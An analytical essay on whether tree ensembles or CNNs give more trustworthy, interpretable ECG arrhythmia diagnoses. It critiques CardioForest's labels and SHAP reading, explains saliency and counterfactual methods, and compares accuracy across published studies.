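The SHAP results show only one of them. QRS duration has the highest average absolute SHAP value, 0.45, followed by the end of the QRS at 0.10. The QRS axis and the start of the QRS complete the top four, which does not include the RR interval.

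Chakma and colleagues also explain one patient's prediction in detail. The forest gave this patient a 100% probability of wide-complex tachycardia:

| Step | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.50 |
| QRS duration (154 ms) | +0.43 |
| End of QRS | +0.04 |
| QRS axis | +0.02 |
| Start of QRS | +0.01 |
| Prediction | 1.00 |

The four contributions add up to the full rise from 0.50 to 1.00, leaving nothing, to two decimal places, for heart rate, even though the model is certain that the patient has a fast heart rhythm. The three overlapping QRS timings account for 0.48 of the 0.50 rise. The starting value of 0.50 probably comes from Chakma and colleagues' decision to give both classes equal total weight in training. They call it the population average, but fewer than one record in five is positive.

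According to the CardioForest paper, the model predicts wide-complex tachycardia "regardless of other feature values" once the QRS exceeds 150 ms. Taken literally, this means it would predict tachycardia in a person with a long-standing bundle branch block, a QRS of 154 ms and a resting heart rate of 65, who does not have it. Under the proposed workflow, a confident positive prediction triggers an immediate alert to the cardiology team.

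The number of positives also suggests that CardioForest detects wide QRS complexes. Chakma and colleagues call 15.46% a realistic rate, but it would mean that roughly one ECG in six showed a life-threatening emergency, in a database that includes ECGs recorded outside hospital stays and emergency visits. A wide QRS at an ordinary heart rate is far more common, since bundle branch block and pacemakers both cause it. *ECG-LLM* (2026) separates the two findings in its MIMIC data, with one test category for "wide QRS tachycardia" and another for a QRS duration above the normal range.

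Another possible explanation for the missing heart rate is that Chakma and colleagues left out every patient with a wide QRS and a normal rate. QRS duration alone would then separate the remaining groups, and the model could classify them without using heart rate. This explanation is no more reassuring, because the model would fail on patients with a wide QRS and a normal rate in a real hospital.

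### How the records got their labels

Which explanation is right depends on how the researchers labeled records as positive. Chakma and colleagues name the label in their preprint but explain how they assigned it only in the journal version. They counted a record as positive if the machine measured a QRS of at least 120 ms and the clinical notes documented a tachyarrhythmia, and as negative if the QRS was shorter than 120 ms and there was no documented arrhythmia. For borderline cases, between 115 and 125 ms, they consulted the cardiologists' reports.

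The design is circular because the same measurement of QRS duration helps define the labels and serves as an input. The forest rediscovered a threshold that its developers had put into the labels, yet Chakma and colleagues interpret the sharp change at 120 ms in their SHAP chart as evidence that the forest learned something clinically meaningful.

The definition also leaves out some ECGs. Bundle branch block at 70 beats a minute fits neither class, nor does atrial fibrillation with a narrow QRS. Cardiologists' reports exist for a little over 600,000 of the 800,035 ECGs, yet the paper counts 123,653 of the full set as positive and treats the rest as normal. The records that fit neither class must therefore have been assigned to one of them.

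The results do not match the definition either. If every positive record had a QRS of at least 120 ms and every negative one a shorter QRS, a single split at 120 ms would classify almost all of them correctly. Errors on borderline cases are unlikely to explain why the forest missed more than a fifth of the positives. A looser label would fit the results better, such as one that counted a record as positive if it had either a wide QRS or certain words in its report. The forest would then catch the positives with a wide QRS and miss those with a narrow one. This is a guess that only the labelling code could confirm.

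The measurements themselves may contain errors. In Chakma and colleagues' table of averages, the mean P-wave axis is 4,973 degrees, although an angle cannot exceed 360, and the mean P-wave duration is about four seconds. The machines probably stored a large placeholder number when they found no P wave. Chakma and colleagues say they corrected implausible values, so the table may describe the data before cleaning.

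### Reasons the model could not have had

The journal version and the preprint both discuss individual ECGs, and the commentary goes beyond the information available to the model. In one example, the heart rate is 105 and the QRS lasts 110 ms, and the forest classifies the ECG as normal with 76% confidence. Chakma and colleagues say it did so by considering P waves, the consistent shape of the QRS and the absence of AV dissociation.

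AV dissociation, in which the atria and ventricles beat independently, is strong evidence of ventricular tachycardia. To find it, a reader compares the timing of P waves and QRS complexes over many beats. CardioForest receives only one P-wave start and one P-wave end for the whole recording, and nothing that describes the shape of the QRS, so it could not have detected AV dissociation or an abnormal QRS shape. A QRS below 120 ms is enough to explain its output. The commentary gives good clinical reasons for the diagnosis, but they do not explain how the model reached it.

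Another example is a supraventricular tachycardia with a rate of 180 beats per minute and a QRS of 130 ms. The forest classifies it as "normal" with 68% confidence, and Chakma and colleagues present this as a success because the rhythm did not start in the ventricles. But their definition of wide-complex tachycardia explicitly includes such rhythms, so by that definition the forest missed a case.

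They add that the low confidence would flag this patient for expert review. But in the workflow Chakma and colleagues set out in the preprint, only predictions with a confidence of 70% to 90% go to an expert. Predictions below 70% go to routine care along with the normal ECGs, so this patient, with a heart rate of 180, would get routine care instead of expert review.

### Readable features as evidence and as reassurance

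CardioForest gives advocates of tree ensembles a real argument. An outsider who knows what tachycardia means can find the model's main weakness, its apparent neglect of heart rate, from a list of ten named inputs and one bar chart, without the code, the data or any knowledge of the individual trees. The same weakness would be harder to find in a CNN that had learned to respond only to wide QRS complexes. A saliency map might highlight the QRS, but that would look equally natural in a model that also used the spacing between beats.

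The same chart misled Chakma and colleagues, who made it. They describe the dominance of QRS duration as "perfectly aligning with established cardiological knowledge". QRS duration is a proper criterion, and nothing suggests that the SHAP values misrepresented the model. But a detector of wide QRS complexes and a good detector of wide-complex tachycardia would both rank QRS duration highly, so its high rank cannot show which of the two they had built. The useful information was which feature was missing from the top of the list, and people checking an explanation tend to look at the features that are there.

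Chakma and colleagues could have settled the matter with simple tests. They could have retrained the forest without the RR interval, or tested it on ECGs from patients with bundle branch block and a normal heart rate. They could also have reported how well the single rule "QRS of at least 120 ms" does on the same records, as Rudin's weaker proposal would require of anyone introducing a more complicated model. None of these tests depends on a SHAP chart, and all would work equally well on a CNN.

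## Whether a neural network's reading can be explained

A CNN that works on the raw signal takes in about 60,000 voltages, with no named measurements to rank. A list of each voltage's contribution to the result would be useless to a doctor, so software usually displays the contributions on the trace as a saliency map. The third premise in the argument for trees is that these maps, and other explanations added to a CNN afterwards, do not show why it produced its result.

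### How Grad-CAM colours an ECG

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, is one of the most popular ways to make a saliency map. It uses the outputs of a late layer of filters, usually the last. By then the network has shortened the recording to far fewer positions, and each filter has one output per position. For a chosen diagnosis, the software works out how much the score would change if each of a filter's outputs rose slightly, and averages this over all positions. The average is the filter's weight, α. The colour at position t is

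max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ(t))

where Aₖ(t) is the output of filter k. Suppose a tiny network has two filters and five positions. One filter responds to the fine ripple of atrial fibrillation and has a weight of 0.5. The other responds to P waves and has a weight of −0.4.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripple filter | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| P-wave filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
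| Weighted sum | 1.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.1 | −1.2 |
| Colour on the map | 1.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

The software then stretches the bottom row over the ten seconds of the ECG. Position 5 contains a clear P wave, which is strong evidence against atrial fibrillation, but it is as blank on the map as position 2, where neither filter responded.

A Grad-CAM heat map can also be very coarse. *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* (Storås, Andersen and colleagues, 2023) used a network whose last layer had only five positions, one for every two seconds of the ECG. The study took the map from the layer before it to get a usable resolution, but a different layer can give a different map. If the first filters span all twelve leads, the later layers don't represent each lead separately, so plain Grad-CAM gives one colouring for all of them.

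### How integrated gradients colours an ECG

Integrated gradients works on the voltages themselves. The software starts from a flat line and fades in the patient's ECG in small steps. At each step it calculates how strongly the score responds to each sample, and it multiplies the average response by the sample's voltage:

relevance of sample i = xᵢ × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the path from the flat line to x

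Suppose a score is the product of two samples, f = x₁ × x₂, with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, so the score is 6. The response to x₁ rises from 0 to 3 along the path and averages 1.5, so the relevance of x₁ is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The response to x₂ averages 1, so the relevance of x₂ is 3 × 1 = 3. The two relevances add up to the score. A shortcut called input times gradient uses only the response at the end of the path. It gives each sample a relevance of 6, for a total of 12, which is twice the score.

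In general, the relevances add up to the difference between the score for the patient's ECG and the score for the flat line. Negative relevances mark evidence against a diagnosis. But a sample at exactly zero volts always gets zero relevance. A missing P wave leaves a nearly flat stretch, so the method can hardly highlight the absence of P waves, the most important sign of atrial fibrillation, directly. It can only mark P waves as evidence against the diagnosis in patients who have them.

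*Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification* (Bender, Beinecke and colleagues, 2022) examines a published network that another team had trained on more than two million Brazilian ECGs. Most earlier studies had shown relevance maps for only a few individual recordings, which Bender and colleagues call anecdotal. They instead averaged the relevance over 200 recordings each of atrial fibrillation, left bundle branch block and normal rhythm.

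Visible P waves counted clearly against atrial fibrillation. In left bundle branch block, the T wave normally points the opposite way from the QRS complex, and T waves pointing the same way counted against that diagnosis. The most relevant leads were those that clinical guidance recommends. The results were similar on a second database from another country. Together, these findings are good evidence that the network had learned some textbook signs.

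They also found that a recording's mean relevance rose with the network's probability, and that values near zero went with wrong answers. The first result is arithmetic, because the relevances add up to the score. The second probably means that the wrong answers tended to be close calls, which the probability alone would have shown. Textbook signs also don't guarantee that a network finds the disease. *UniCoMTE* reports that the same published network detected only 54% of the recordings with atrial fibrillation, though there were only about 13.

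### Testing whether a map is faithful

A map that agrees with a cardiology textbook is plausible, but it may not show what the network relied on. Researchers can test whether it is faithful by altering the samples it marks as important and measuring how much worse the network performs. In *xECGArch*, Goettling, Hammer and colleagues (2024) ran this test on 13 methods for producing such maps, using single-lead ECGs and two CNNs that detect atrial fibrillation. The short-term network processes 0.6 seconds at a time, about one beat, and the long-term network processes the full ten seconds.

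For each method, the team altered the ECG samples in order, starting with those the method rated most relevant. They either replaced the samples with a straight line between their neighbours or set them to zero. A higher score means that the network's error rose sooner, so the method had found samples that mattered to the network.

| Method that ranked the samples | Straight line, short-term | Straight line, long-term | Zero, short-term | Zero, long-term |
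|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Taylor decomposition | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Grad-CAM variant | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Input times gradient | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Random order | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Deep Taylor decomposition passes the score back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the inputs at each step. It did very well in the two tests that used straight lines but no better than chance in the two that used zeros, where input times gradient scored highest. Goettling and colleagues recommend deep Taylor decomposition as 24% better than the runner-up, but that figure matches the average of the two straight-line scores and leaves out the tests with zeros.

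The team may still have made the right choice. Input times gradient estimates how much the score would change if a sample became zero, so it has an advantage when the test sets samples to zero. Zeros can also create sudden jumps in the trace that no heart produces. When the team zeroed samples at random, the error rose from the start, whereas replacing random samples with straight lines made little difference until about 70% of them had been replaced. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, likewise warns that replacing features with a fixed value can distort such tests. But if the best-scoring method depends on how the testers remove a wave, any claim that a map is faithful must specify which test it passed.

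The choice of explanation method also changes what a doctor sees. On one ECG without atrial fibrillation, deep Taylor decomposition marked the P waves of all 14 regular beats. Input times gradient marked two of them, although the network and its answer were the same.

A second kind of test replaces the network's trained weights with random ones. A map that shows how the network reached its answer should then change completely. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), two methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, produce maps that do not depend on the weights. These maps mainly trace outlines in the input. On an ECG, such a method would probably highlight the QRS complexes, which would look medically sensible even if the network had learned nothing. This result does not apply to ordinary Grad-CAM, which is a different method. The test also has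 flaws, as *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) notes, and is best used alongside others.

### Where the network responded, but not why

If a map highlights the QRS complex, the network may have used the complex's height, its shape or something else, as van de Leur, Bos and colleagues (2022) point out in *Inherently explainable deep neural network-based interpretation of electrocardiograms using variational auto-encoders*. A doctor will tend to assume that the network used the same feature the doctor would have used.

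Rhythm is harder to explain with a map that highlights parts of the ECG, because rhythm lies in the spacing between beats. In the xECGArch study, the long-term network's maps highlighted the R peaks whether or not the network diagnosed atrial fibrillation. The network presumably compared the intervals between peaks, but the maps look much the same for either diagnosis, so a doctor would have to measure the intervals to learn anything from them.

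*Time series saliency maps* (2025) measured a similar problem in a network that estimates heart rate from the pulse wave recorded by an optical sensor. Deleting the 3% of time points that mattered most changed the estimate by an average of 10 beats a minute, while deleting the top 3% of frequencies changed it by 66. The network relied on a repeating pattern that a map along the time axis mostly missed. For some arrhythmias, a map of frequencies might show more faithfully what a network relies on, although few cardiologists would find it easier to read.

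Saliency maps have been more useful to developers who already know that an answer is wrong. Pantelidis, Mystakidi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond black-box electrocardiogram analysis*, trained a CNN to distinguish five fast rhythms and examined its errors with Grad-CAM. In atrial flutter, the maps highlighted the flutter waves. They also helped explain two kinds of error: the network mistook the wide QRS complexes of paced hearts for ventricular tachycardia, and in noisy recordings it detected P waves that were not there and reported flutter. Developers can add paced and noisy ECGs to the training data to address these errors. A doctor at the bedside does not know which answers are wrong, and highlighted noise can look like a P wave.

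In *ECG-XPLAIM*, Pantelidis, Ruipérez-Campillo and colleagues (2025) adapted Grad-CAM to make a map for each lead and judged the maps by eye. The highlighted segments made physiological sense. However, the network's sensitivity for a long QT interval fell from 93% on the database it was trained on to 69% on PTB-XL, and only testing on PTB-XL revealed the drop. The QT interval is also the time between two points on the trace, so highlighting the T wave cannot show whether the network measured it.

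*Improving ECG Classification Interpretability using Saliency Maps* (Jones, Deligianni and Dalton, 2022) proposes a better way to find hidden faults, which is to summarise the maps of all the beats in a class. If a network relies on something irrelevant, such as where the electrodes sat, this may show in the summary even if no single map looks odd. But the clearest warning again came from ordinary testing, in which precision, recall and F1 dropped by 40 to 60% on patients who had not been in the training data.

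Clinicians have been unenthusiastic about such maps. Storås and colleagues showed two physicians Grad-CAM maps from a network that predicts a patient's sex from the ECG. The physicians expected the maps to highlight the same part of each QRS in every beat, but the maps usually did not. The physicians could not connect the colours to any feature of the ECG, and they trusted the network less afterwards. This was a hard test because doctors cannot tell sex from an ECG, so the physicians had nothing to compare the maps with. The network was also only 74% accurate, so losing some trust in it may have been reasonable. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* reports that clinicians in usability studies find explanations "somewhat helpful", mostly as reassurance, and that the explanations rarely change a patient's treatment.

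### Showing the ECG that would have changed the answer

A counterfactual explanation shows what would have to be different for the network to call an ECG normal. UniCoMTE builds one from a normal training ECG that resembles the patient's. It searches for the smallest set of pieces from that ECG that, when swapped into the patient's, changes the network's answer to "normal". Each piece covers one lead for part of the recording, and on average UniCoMTE needed 2.93 pieces. The doctor sees the altered trace in red beneath the original.

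This explanation is based on a direct test, in which the software ran the network on the altered ECG and the answer changed. However, the alteration is only one of many possible ones. The method also works on any type of model, including a tree ensemble together with its measuring software.

Seven clinicians specialising in cardiology rated the explanations 3.69 out of 5 on average. Explanations for right bundle branch block scored highest, at 4.04, and those for sinus bradycardia scored lowest, at 3.11. In one altered ECG, the swaps removed a left bundle branch block but disturbed the PR intervals, so the patient appeared to have a different conduction problem.

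The clinicians rated how far each explanation made the diagnostic criteria more apparent. This measures agreement with medical knowledge, not faithfulness to how the network reached its answer. Two of the worst-rated explanations were for sinus bradycardia, where both the original and the "normal" version had a heart rate of about 50. The clinicians were right that this does not explain bradycardia. But if the swap did change the network's answer, it exposed a fault, because the network classified an ECG with a heart rate of about 50 as normal. Clinicians will often give low ratings to accurate explanations of bad decisions.

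### Networks that use concepts or stored examples

Concept-based methods explain a network's reading using medical terms chosen in advance. In a typical test, researchers collect ECGs with and without a sign such as a long PR interval and find the direction in the network's internal values that best separates the two groups. They then calculate whether moving an ECG's internal values in that direction raises the score for a diagnosis. If it does for 90% of recordings with first-degree heart block, the network is probably sensitive to the PR interval or something closely tied to it. The test covers only the concepts researchers thought to try, so it cannot reveal an unexpected shortcut.

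*Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* includes concept-based approaches among the methods researchers have applied to ECG networks, but there is little evidence yet of how clinicians respond to these approaches. Developers can also build the concepts into the network. Goettling and colleagues describe a CNN by Jo and colleagues that has separate modules for detecting P waves and irregular RR intervals. Its intermediate results are close to the reasons a cardiologist would give for diagnosing atrial fibrillation, though how each module reaches its result is still opaque.

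Prototype networks compare a new ECG with stored examples, as in the designs that Rudin approves of. *ProtoECGNet* (Sethi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for all 71 labels in PTB-XL. It has one branch for rhythm, one for the shape of the waves and one for abnormalities that affect the whole recording. During training, each branch learns a set of typical patterns, and the software links each pattern to the most similar piece of a real training ECG. The network then compares a new ECG with each stored piece and combines the similarities into a score for each diagnosis. The doctor can see the stored ECG that contributed most.

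The stored ECG explains the network's reading more faithfully than a saliency map does, but incompletely, because the network compares internal values and not the traces themselves. In one example, the network classified an ECG as showing a heart attack because of a similarity of 9.09 to a stored ECG. Sethi and colleagues, who built the network, had to infer what the two ECGs had in common, and they write that the match "appears" to rest on raised ST segments, the parts of the trace between the QRS complex and the T wave.

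A cardiologist and an internist rated the stored examples from 1 to 5. The cardiologist gave them 4.29 for how typical they were of the diagnosis, and the internist gave 3.59. Both found them clear. The physicians saw no new patients or predictions, so they rated the quality of the examples, not whether comparing an ECG with them helps anyone read it. Sethi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the effect on trust or diagnostic accuracy. The network's average AUROC was 0.913, against 0.925 for an ordinary CNN, but the gap was wider on the rhythm labels, at 0.906 against 0.940.

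### Turning the ECG into a few adjustable factors

Van de Leur and colleagues took a different approach with FactorECG. They trained a network on 1.1 million ECGs to compress an average heartbeat into a few numbers, called factors, and then redraw the beat from them. The network ended up using 21 factors. Anyone can find out what a factor means by raising or lowering it and watching the redrawn beat change. A logistic regression makes a diagnosis from the factors, so each factor has one visible weight.

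Some factors correspond closely to familiar measurements. Factor 10, for example, has a correlation of 0.96 with heart rate. Others correspond less closely. The factor closest to QRS duration has a correlation of −0.47 with it, which accounts for only about 22% of the variation (0.47²), so a doctor who read that factor as "QRS duration" would often be misled.

The system is weak on arrhythmias because an average beat does not show irregular RR intervals or an occasional early beat. The redrawn traces were also least accurate for ventricular tachycardia and some heart attacks. Five cardiologists or electrophysiologists labelled the test ECGs, but the study did not ask clinicians to judge the explanations.

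Van de Leur and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.94 for their explainable model on ordinary ECG diagnoses, against 0.96 for an opaque network, and concluded that explainability need not reduce performance. However, they gave the opaque network the same average beats as the explainable model. *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models* (Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues, 2025) included a CNN given the full ten seconds of the ECG, and used a more detailed set of 80 factors.

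| Model | Error in predicting age (years) | AUROC for sex | AUROC for death within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, full ten seconds | 7.5 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| CNN, one average beat | 7.6 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| CNN, beat redrawn from the factors | 8.3 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Small opaque network on the factors | 8.4 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Linear model on the factors | 10.0 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

The biggest losses mostly came at the last step, when a readable model replaced an opaque one. The factors still held much of the information, but a simple weighted sum could not use all of it. Doctors do not normally read age, sex or risk of death from an ECG, so the loss may be smaller for arrhythmias with clear textbook criteria.

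### Do explanations make doctors more accurate?

Few of these evaluations involve a doctor making a diagnosis. *Painting the black box white* (Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues, 2022) reports one that does. In Siena, 44 cardiology residents and specialists read 20 ECGs with help from what they were told was an AI. In fact, the researchers had set its answers, 70% of which were right, and a cardiologist had written the explanations. Eight of the 20 explanations were wrong or not fully relevant. Twenty-one of the doctors gave a diagnosis first and could change it after seeing the AI's answer. The other 23 saw the AI's answer with the ECG before giving a diagnosis. Both groups could change their diagnosis after reading the explanation.

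The doctors rated the wrong explanations almost as highly as the correct ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. Yet doctors who rated the explanations highly tended to end with much more trust in the AI (a correlation of 0.71). Trust rose significantly among the residents but not among the specialists. Doctors who rated the explanations highly also changed their diagnoses more often. This link was statistically significant for changes from wrong to right, but weaker and not significant for changes from right to wrong.

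The study recorded a diagnosis before and after each explanation, so it could show whether explanations improve accuracy. But its five research questions were about trust, ratings and changed diagnoses, not accuracy with and without explanations. The UniCoMTE, ProtoECGNet and Grad-CAM evaluations did not measure this either. So these studies provide no good evidence that explaining a CNN's reading makes doctors' arrhythmia diagnoses more or less accurate.

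Readers in the Siena study often could not tell sound explanations from faulty ones. The explanations were short texts in medical language, like the reports that Khalid and colleagues generated from SHAP values, so the result does not help the case for tree ensembles.

### A difference of kind or of degree

Post-hoc explanations of tree ensembles and CNNs have much in common. SHAP values depend on what stands in for an unknown feature, and integrated gradients similarly depends on the trace it starts from. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes one checklist for both, under which researchers report a randomisation check, a measure of faithfulness and a measure of stability, and warn readers when a Shapley method is applied to correlated features.

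The main advantage of a SHAP chart over a saliency map is that an entry such as "QRS duration 154 ms" shows which property mattered and gives a value a doctor can check, whereas colouring the QRS complex does neither. This advantage comes from the model's inputs, not from the trees, so a forest that uses wavelet statistics lacks it and a CNN with a module for P waves has some of it. For two of their tasks, van de Leur and colleagues combined a network with a tree ensemble by feeding the network's factors to XGBoost, and they explained the result with SHAP.

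Tree ensembles and CNNs therefore differ only in degree. A model such as Rieg's 11-split tree is different in kind from both, because its explanation is the whole calculation. Prototype networks and logistic regression on learned factors fall in between, because a doctor can follow the last step but not the network that produces its inputs.

The difference of degree matters more for some diagnoses than for others. If a map shows that an alarm for atrial flutter came from one stretch of lead II, a doctor can look there for flutter waves and accept or reject the alarm without knowing anything else about the network. In a wide-complex tachycardia, the evidence for a ventricular or a supraventricular origin lies largely in the same QRS complexes, so a map that highlights them does not help the doctor choose between the two.

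## How much accuracy tree ensembles give up

If explanations of tree ensembles and CNNs differ only in degree, the choice between them depends heavily on accuracy. The fourth premise is that tree ensembles are only slightly less accurate. Papers that support this premise often compare their own trees with a network that someone else tested on different patients, as the CardioForest paper did. A fair comparison trains both models on the same recordings and tests them on the same unseen patients.

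In theory, the network should win eventually. Software computes every feature from the signal, so a network that receives the signal could learn to compute the feature too. With unlimited training data,

lowest possible error from the signal ≤ lowest possible error from the features

A list of measurements leaves out most of the information in an ECG's 60,000 voltages. But a network has to learn what a QRS complex is from a limited number of examples, while a forest receives the QRS duration as an input. The accuracy gap should therefore depend on how many ECGs are available and whether the features include what the diagnosis requires.

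### Two competitions, three years apart

PhysioNet, a public archive of medical recordings, runs a yearly competition that tests each team's program on recordings the team has never seen. In 2017, teams had to sort single-lead recordings into atrial fibrillation, normal rhythm, other rhythms and noise. According to Clifford, Liu and colleagues, in *AF Classification from a Short Single Lead ECG Recording*, patients made the recordings themselves, and each lasted between 9 and 61 seconds. Four teams tied for first place with an F1 of 0.83, and the top 11 were within 2% of one another.

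Advocates of trees can fairly cite this result, but it only partly supports them. The four winning papers listed by PhysioNet (2017) all used measured features, and none relied on a CNN alone, although two included neural networks. One used a random forest and another a classifier built on time and frequency features. The third, ENCASE, combined expert features with deep networks. The fourth gave clinically meaningful features to two classifiers, one of which was a recurrent network that processed the beats in order.

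By 2020 the task had grown to 27 diagnoses, with 43,101 twelve-lead ECGs for training. *Multilabel 12-Lead Electrocardiogram Classification Using Gradient Boosting Tree Ensemble* (Wong, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes an XGBoost entry that used 18,950 features. These were age, sex and 1,579 features from each of the twelve leads: 763 from the full signal, 763 from the clearest heartbeat and 53 from the RR intervals.

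The competition's score gives partial credit for confusing clinically similar diagnoses. A perfect program scores 1, and one that always outputs "normal rhythm" scores 0. Wong and colleagues' entry scored 0.476 on the validation set. On the final test set it scored −0.080, worse than always outputting "normal rhythm", and ranked 36th of 41.

Wong and colleagues report that the first step of their method, training models on all 18,950 features to find the best 1,000, exceeded the organisers' time limit. They therefore chose the 1,000 features on their own computers, using the released recordings, and warned that the choice might not suit the hidden data. But the submitted program used the same shortcut when it scored 0.476, so the shortcut alone cannot explain the collapse.

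A change of hospital is a more likely cause. *Practical Lessons on 12-Lead ECG Classification* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the validation set drew on two sources that had also supplied training data. The test set also included 10,000 ECGs, 60% of its total, from an undisclosed source that had supplied no training data. Some of Wong and colleagues' features may have been unreliable on recordings from a new source. They took the middle 2,000 samples of each recording, which cover four seconds at 500 samples a second but eight seconds at 250. The same Fourier coefficient would therefore describe different frequencies on machines with different sampling rates.

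Networks' scores also fell on the final test, though by much less. *Potential of Rule-Based Methods and Deep Learning Architectures for ECG Diagnostics* reports a network whose score fell from 0.426 to 0.298 and that still finished 12th. The winning entry, from Natarajan and colleagues (2020), fell from 0.587 to 0.533. *A Wide and Deep Transformer Neural Network for 12-Lead ECG Classification* describes their model as a transformer, a network that learns which parts of a recording to relate to one another. It also used hand-made features that a random forest had selected as important.

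Hong and colleagues counted the methods used in all 41 ranked entries. Every team in the top ten used a CNN. Hong and colleagues report that none of those ten used hand-made features, but this conflicts with the winners' own description. Of the 15 teams they counted as using such features, seven had no deep network. The ranking is weaker evidence for networks than it looks, because the teams also differed in skill, effort and the amount of extra data they used.

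### The same recordings for both models

Zvuloni, Read and colleagues (2022), in *On Merging Feature Engineering and Deep Learning*, provide a much better-controlled comparison. They had 2.3 million 12-lead ECGs from a telehealth network in Minas Gerais, Brazil, and trained a random forest and a deep CNN to detect six arrhythmias and conduction disorders. The random forest used measurements of wave shape and heart-rate variability, selected from a list of 543, while the CNN used the ECG signal. They tested both on 827 ECGs that cardiologists had labelled.

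The main measure was AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of a program's alarms are correct as it detects more of the true cases. The forest averaged 0.92 and the network 0.91. The forest did slightly better on atrial fibrillation (0.89 against 0.87), while the network did better on right bundle branch block (0.98 against 0.94).

This is the best result for the fourth premise, but the test set was small. Only 11 of the 827 ECGs had atrial fibrillation as their sole finding, so one recording could shift the result by several points. Zvuloni and colleagues report that the differences between the models are statistically significant, but they tested 1,000 random draws from the same 827 ECGs, and with enough draws almost any difference will look significant. They acknowledge that the small number of cases limits the comparison. The data rule out a large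 gap between the two models, but not a gap of a few points in either direction.

Trees have a firmer advantage in how much training data they need. In the training curves, the forest reached its best average with 100,000 ECGs, while the network needed about 500,000 to match it. A hospital group with a modest archive might therefore get better results from a forest.

In *PTB-XL+, a comprehensive electrocardiographic feature dataset*, Strodthoff, Mehari and colleagues (2023) used three programs to measure almost all the recordings in the public database PTB-XL. They trained a random forest on each set of measurements and compared the forests with the published scores of a CNN on the same test recordings. The table gives the average AUROC for different groups of labels.

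| Labels | CNN on the signal | Forest, Glasgow software | Forest, GE software | Forest, ECGDeli software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 71 | 0.925 | 0.875 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| 44 diagnoses | 0.937 | 0.907 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
| 19 wave shapes | 0.896 | 0.803 | 0.794 | 0.776 |
| 12 rhythms | 0.957 | 0.945 | 0.870 | 0.964 |

Over all the labels, the best forest scored a healthy person higher than a patient in 12.5% of pairs, against 7.5% for the CNN. The gap is widest for wave shapes, where a few numbers describe the trace poorly. On rhythms, one forest scored 0.007 higher, but on a tenth of the database that difference could easily be chance.

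For rhythms, the choice of measuring software affected accuracy far more than the choice between a forest and a CNN. The GE and Glasgow programs take most of their measurements from one typical beat, which hides irregularity. ECGDeli measures every beat and reports how much the values vary. When Strodthoff and colleagues used only the ECGDeli features that the Glasgow program also provides, the forest's AUROC for rhythms fell from 0.964 to 0.906.

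In an earlier comparison on PTB-XL, Bickmann and colleagues' trees outperformed a CNN, but only on the 46% of recordings for which they had features. With nearly the whole database included, the CNN was ahead on everything except rhythm.

A newer study using the PTB-XL+ features seems to reverse that finding. In *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features*, Zhou, Luo and Du (2026) trained XGBoost to detect a thickened main pumping chamber and report an AUROC of 0.986, about four to six points above published deep-learning results on the database. But they excluded every other kind of abnormal ECG, so their model only had to separate thickened hearts from normal ones, while the networks had to detect them among patients with all sorts of heart disease. Zhou and colleagues mention the simpler task as one reason for their higher score, and their results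 suggest it is the main one, since a plain logistic regression reached 0.974.

In the largest comparison, a deep network outperformed a tree ensemble. Kalmady, Salimi and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validation of machine learning algorithms based on electrocardiograms*, used 1.6 million ECGs from 244,077 patients in Alberta, Canada. They trained a ResNet, a deep CNN with shortcuts between its layers, on the ECG traces and XGBoost on the ECG machines' routine measurements, and gave both models the patients' age and sex. On 97,631 patients held out of training, the ResNet's AUROC was 5.2 points higher on average across 15 heart conditions. The two models performed equally well on atrioventricular (heart) block, which the PR interval helps to detect.

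Kalmady and colleagues took their labels from hospital diagnosis codes, which do not always describe what the ECG shows. For example, a patient coded for atrial fibrillation may have been in normal rhythm during the first ECG. The models therefore had to predict diagnoses that the ECG did not show as well as identify those it did, which may have helped the network.

The network's higher AUROC did not make it useful for detecting every condition. For ventricular tachycardia, it had a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 88%. Only 0.6% of the ECGs belonged to patients with that diagnosis, so about 3% of the ECGs it flagged were true positives.

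### When nobody knows what to measure

Cardiologists designed the usual ECG measurements to diagnose particular disorders, so these measurements may miss features that predict outcomes not traditionally read from an ECG. The next table combines Zvuloni and colleagues' two other tasks with the death predictions in *Towards artificial intelligence-based learning health system for population-level mortality prediction using electrocardiograms*, which used the Alberta data. R² is the share of the variation in age that a model accounts for.

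| What the model predicts | Trees on measurements | Network on the signal | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation within five years | 0.86 | 0.87 | AUROC |
| Death within 30 days | 0.782 | 0.843 | AUROC |
| Death within one year | 0.784 | 0.812 | AUROC |
| Death within five years | 0.746 | 0.798 | AUROC |
| Age | 0.60 | 0.83 | R² |

The forest's age estimates were off by 10.6 years on average, and the network's by 6.3. The network was more accurate at every training set size, from a thousand ECGs upwards.

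The exception is predicting future atrial fibrillation. The forest was better on small training sets, and the network caught up only at about 700,000 ECGs. The features Zvuloni and colleagues used had long been used to diagnose rhythm disorders, and they apparently captured most of the information in the ECG about this risk too. The training data ended at 806,000 ECGs, so the study doesn't show whether the network would have gained further on the forest with more data.

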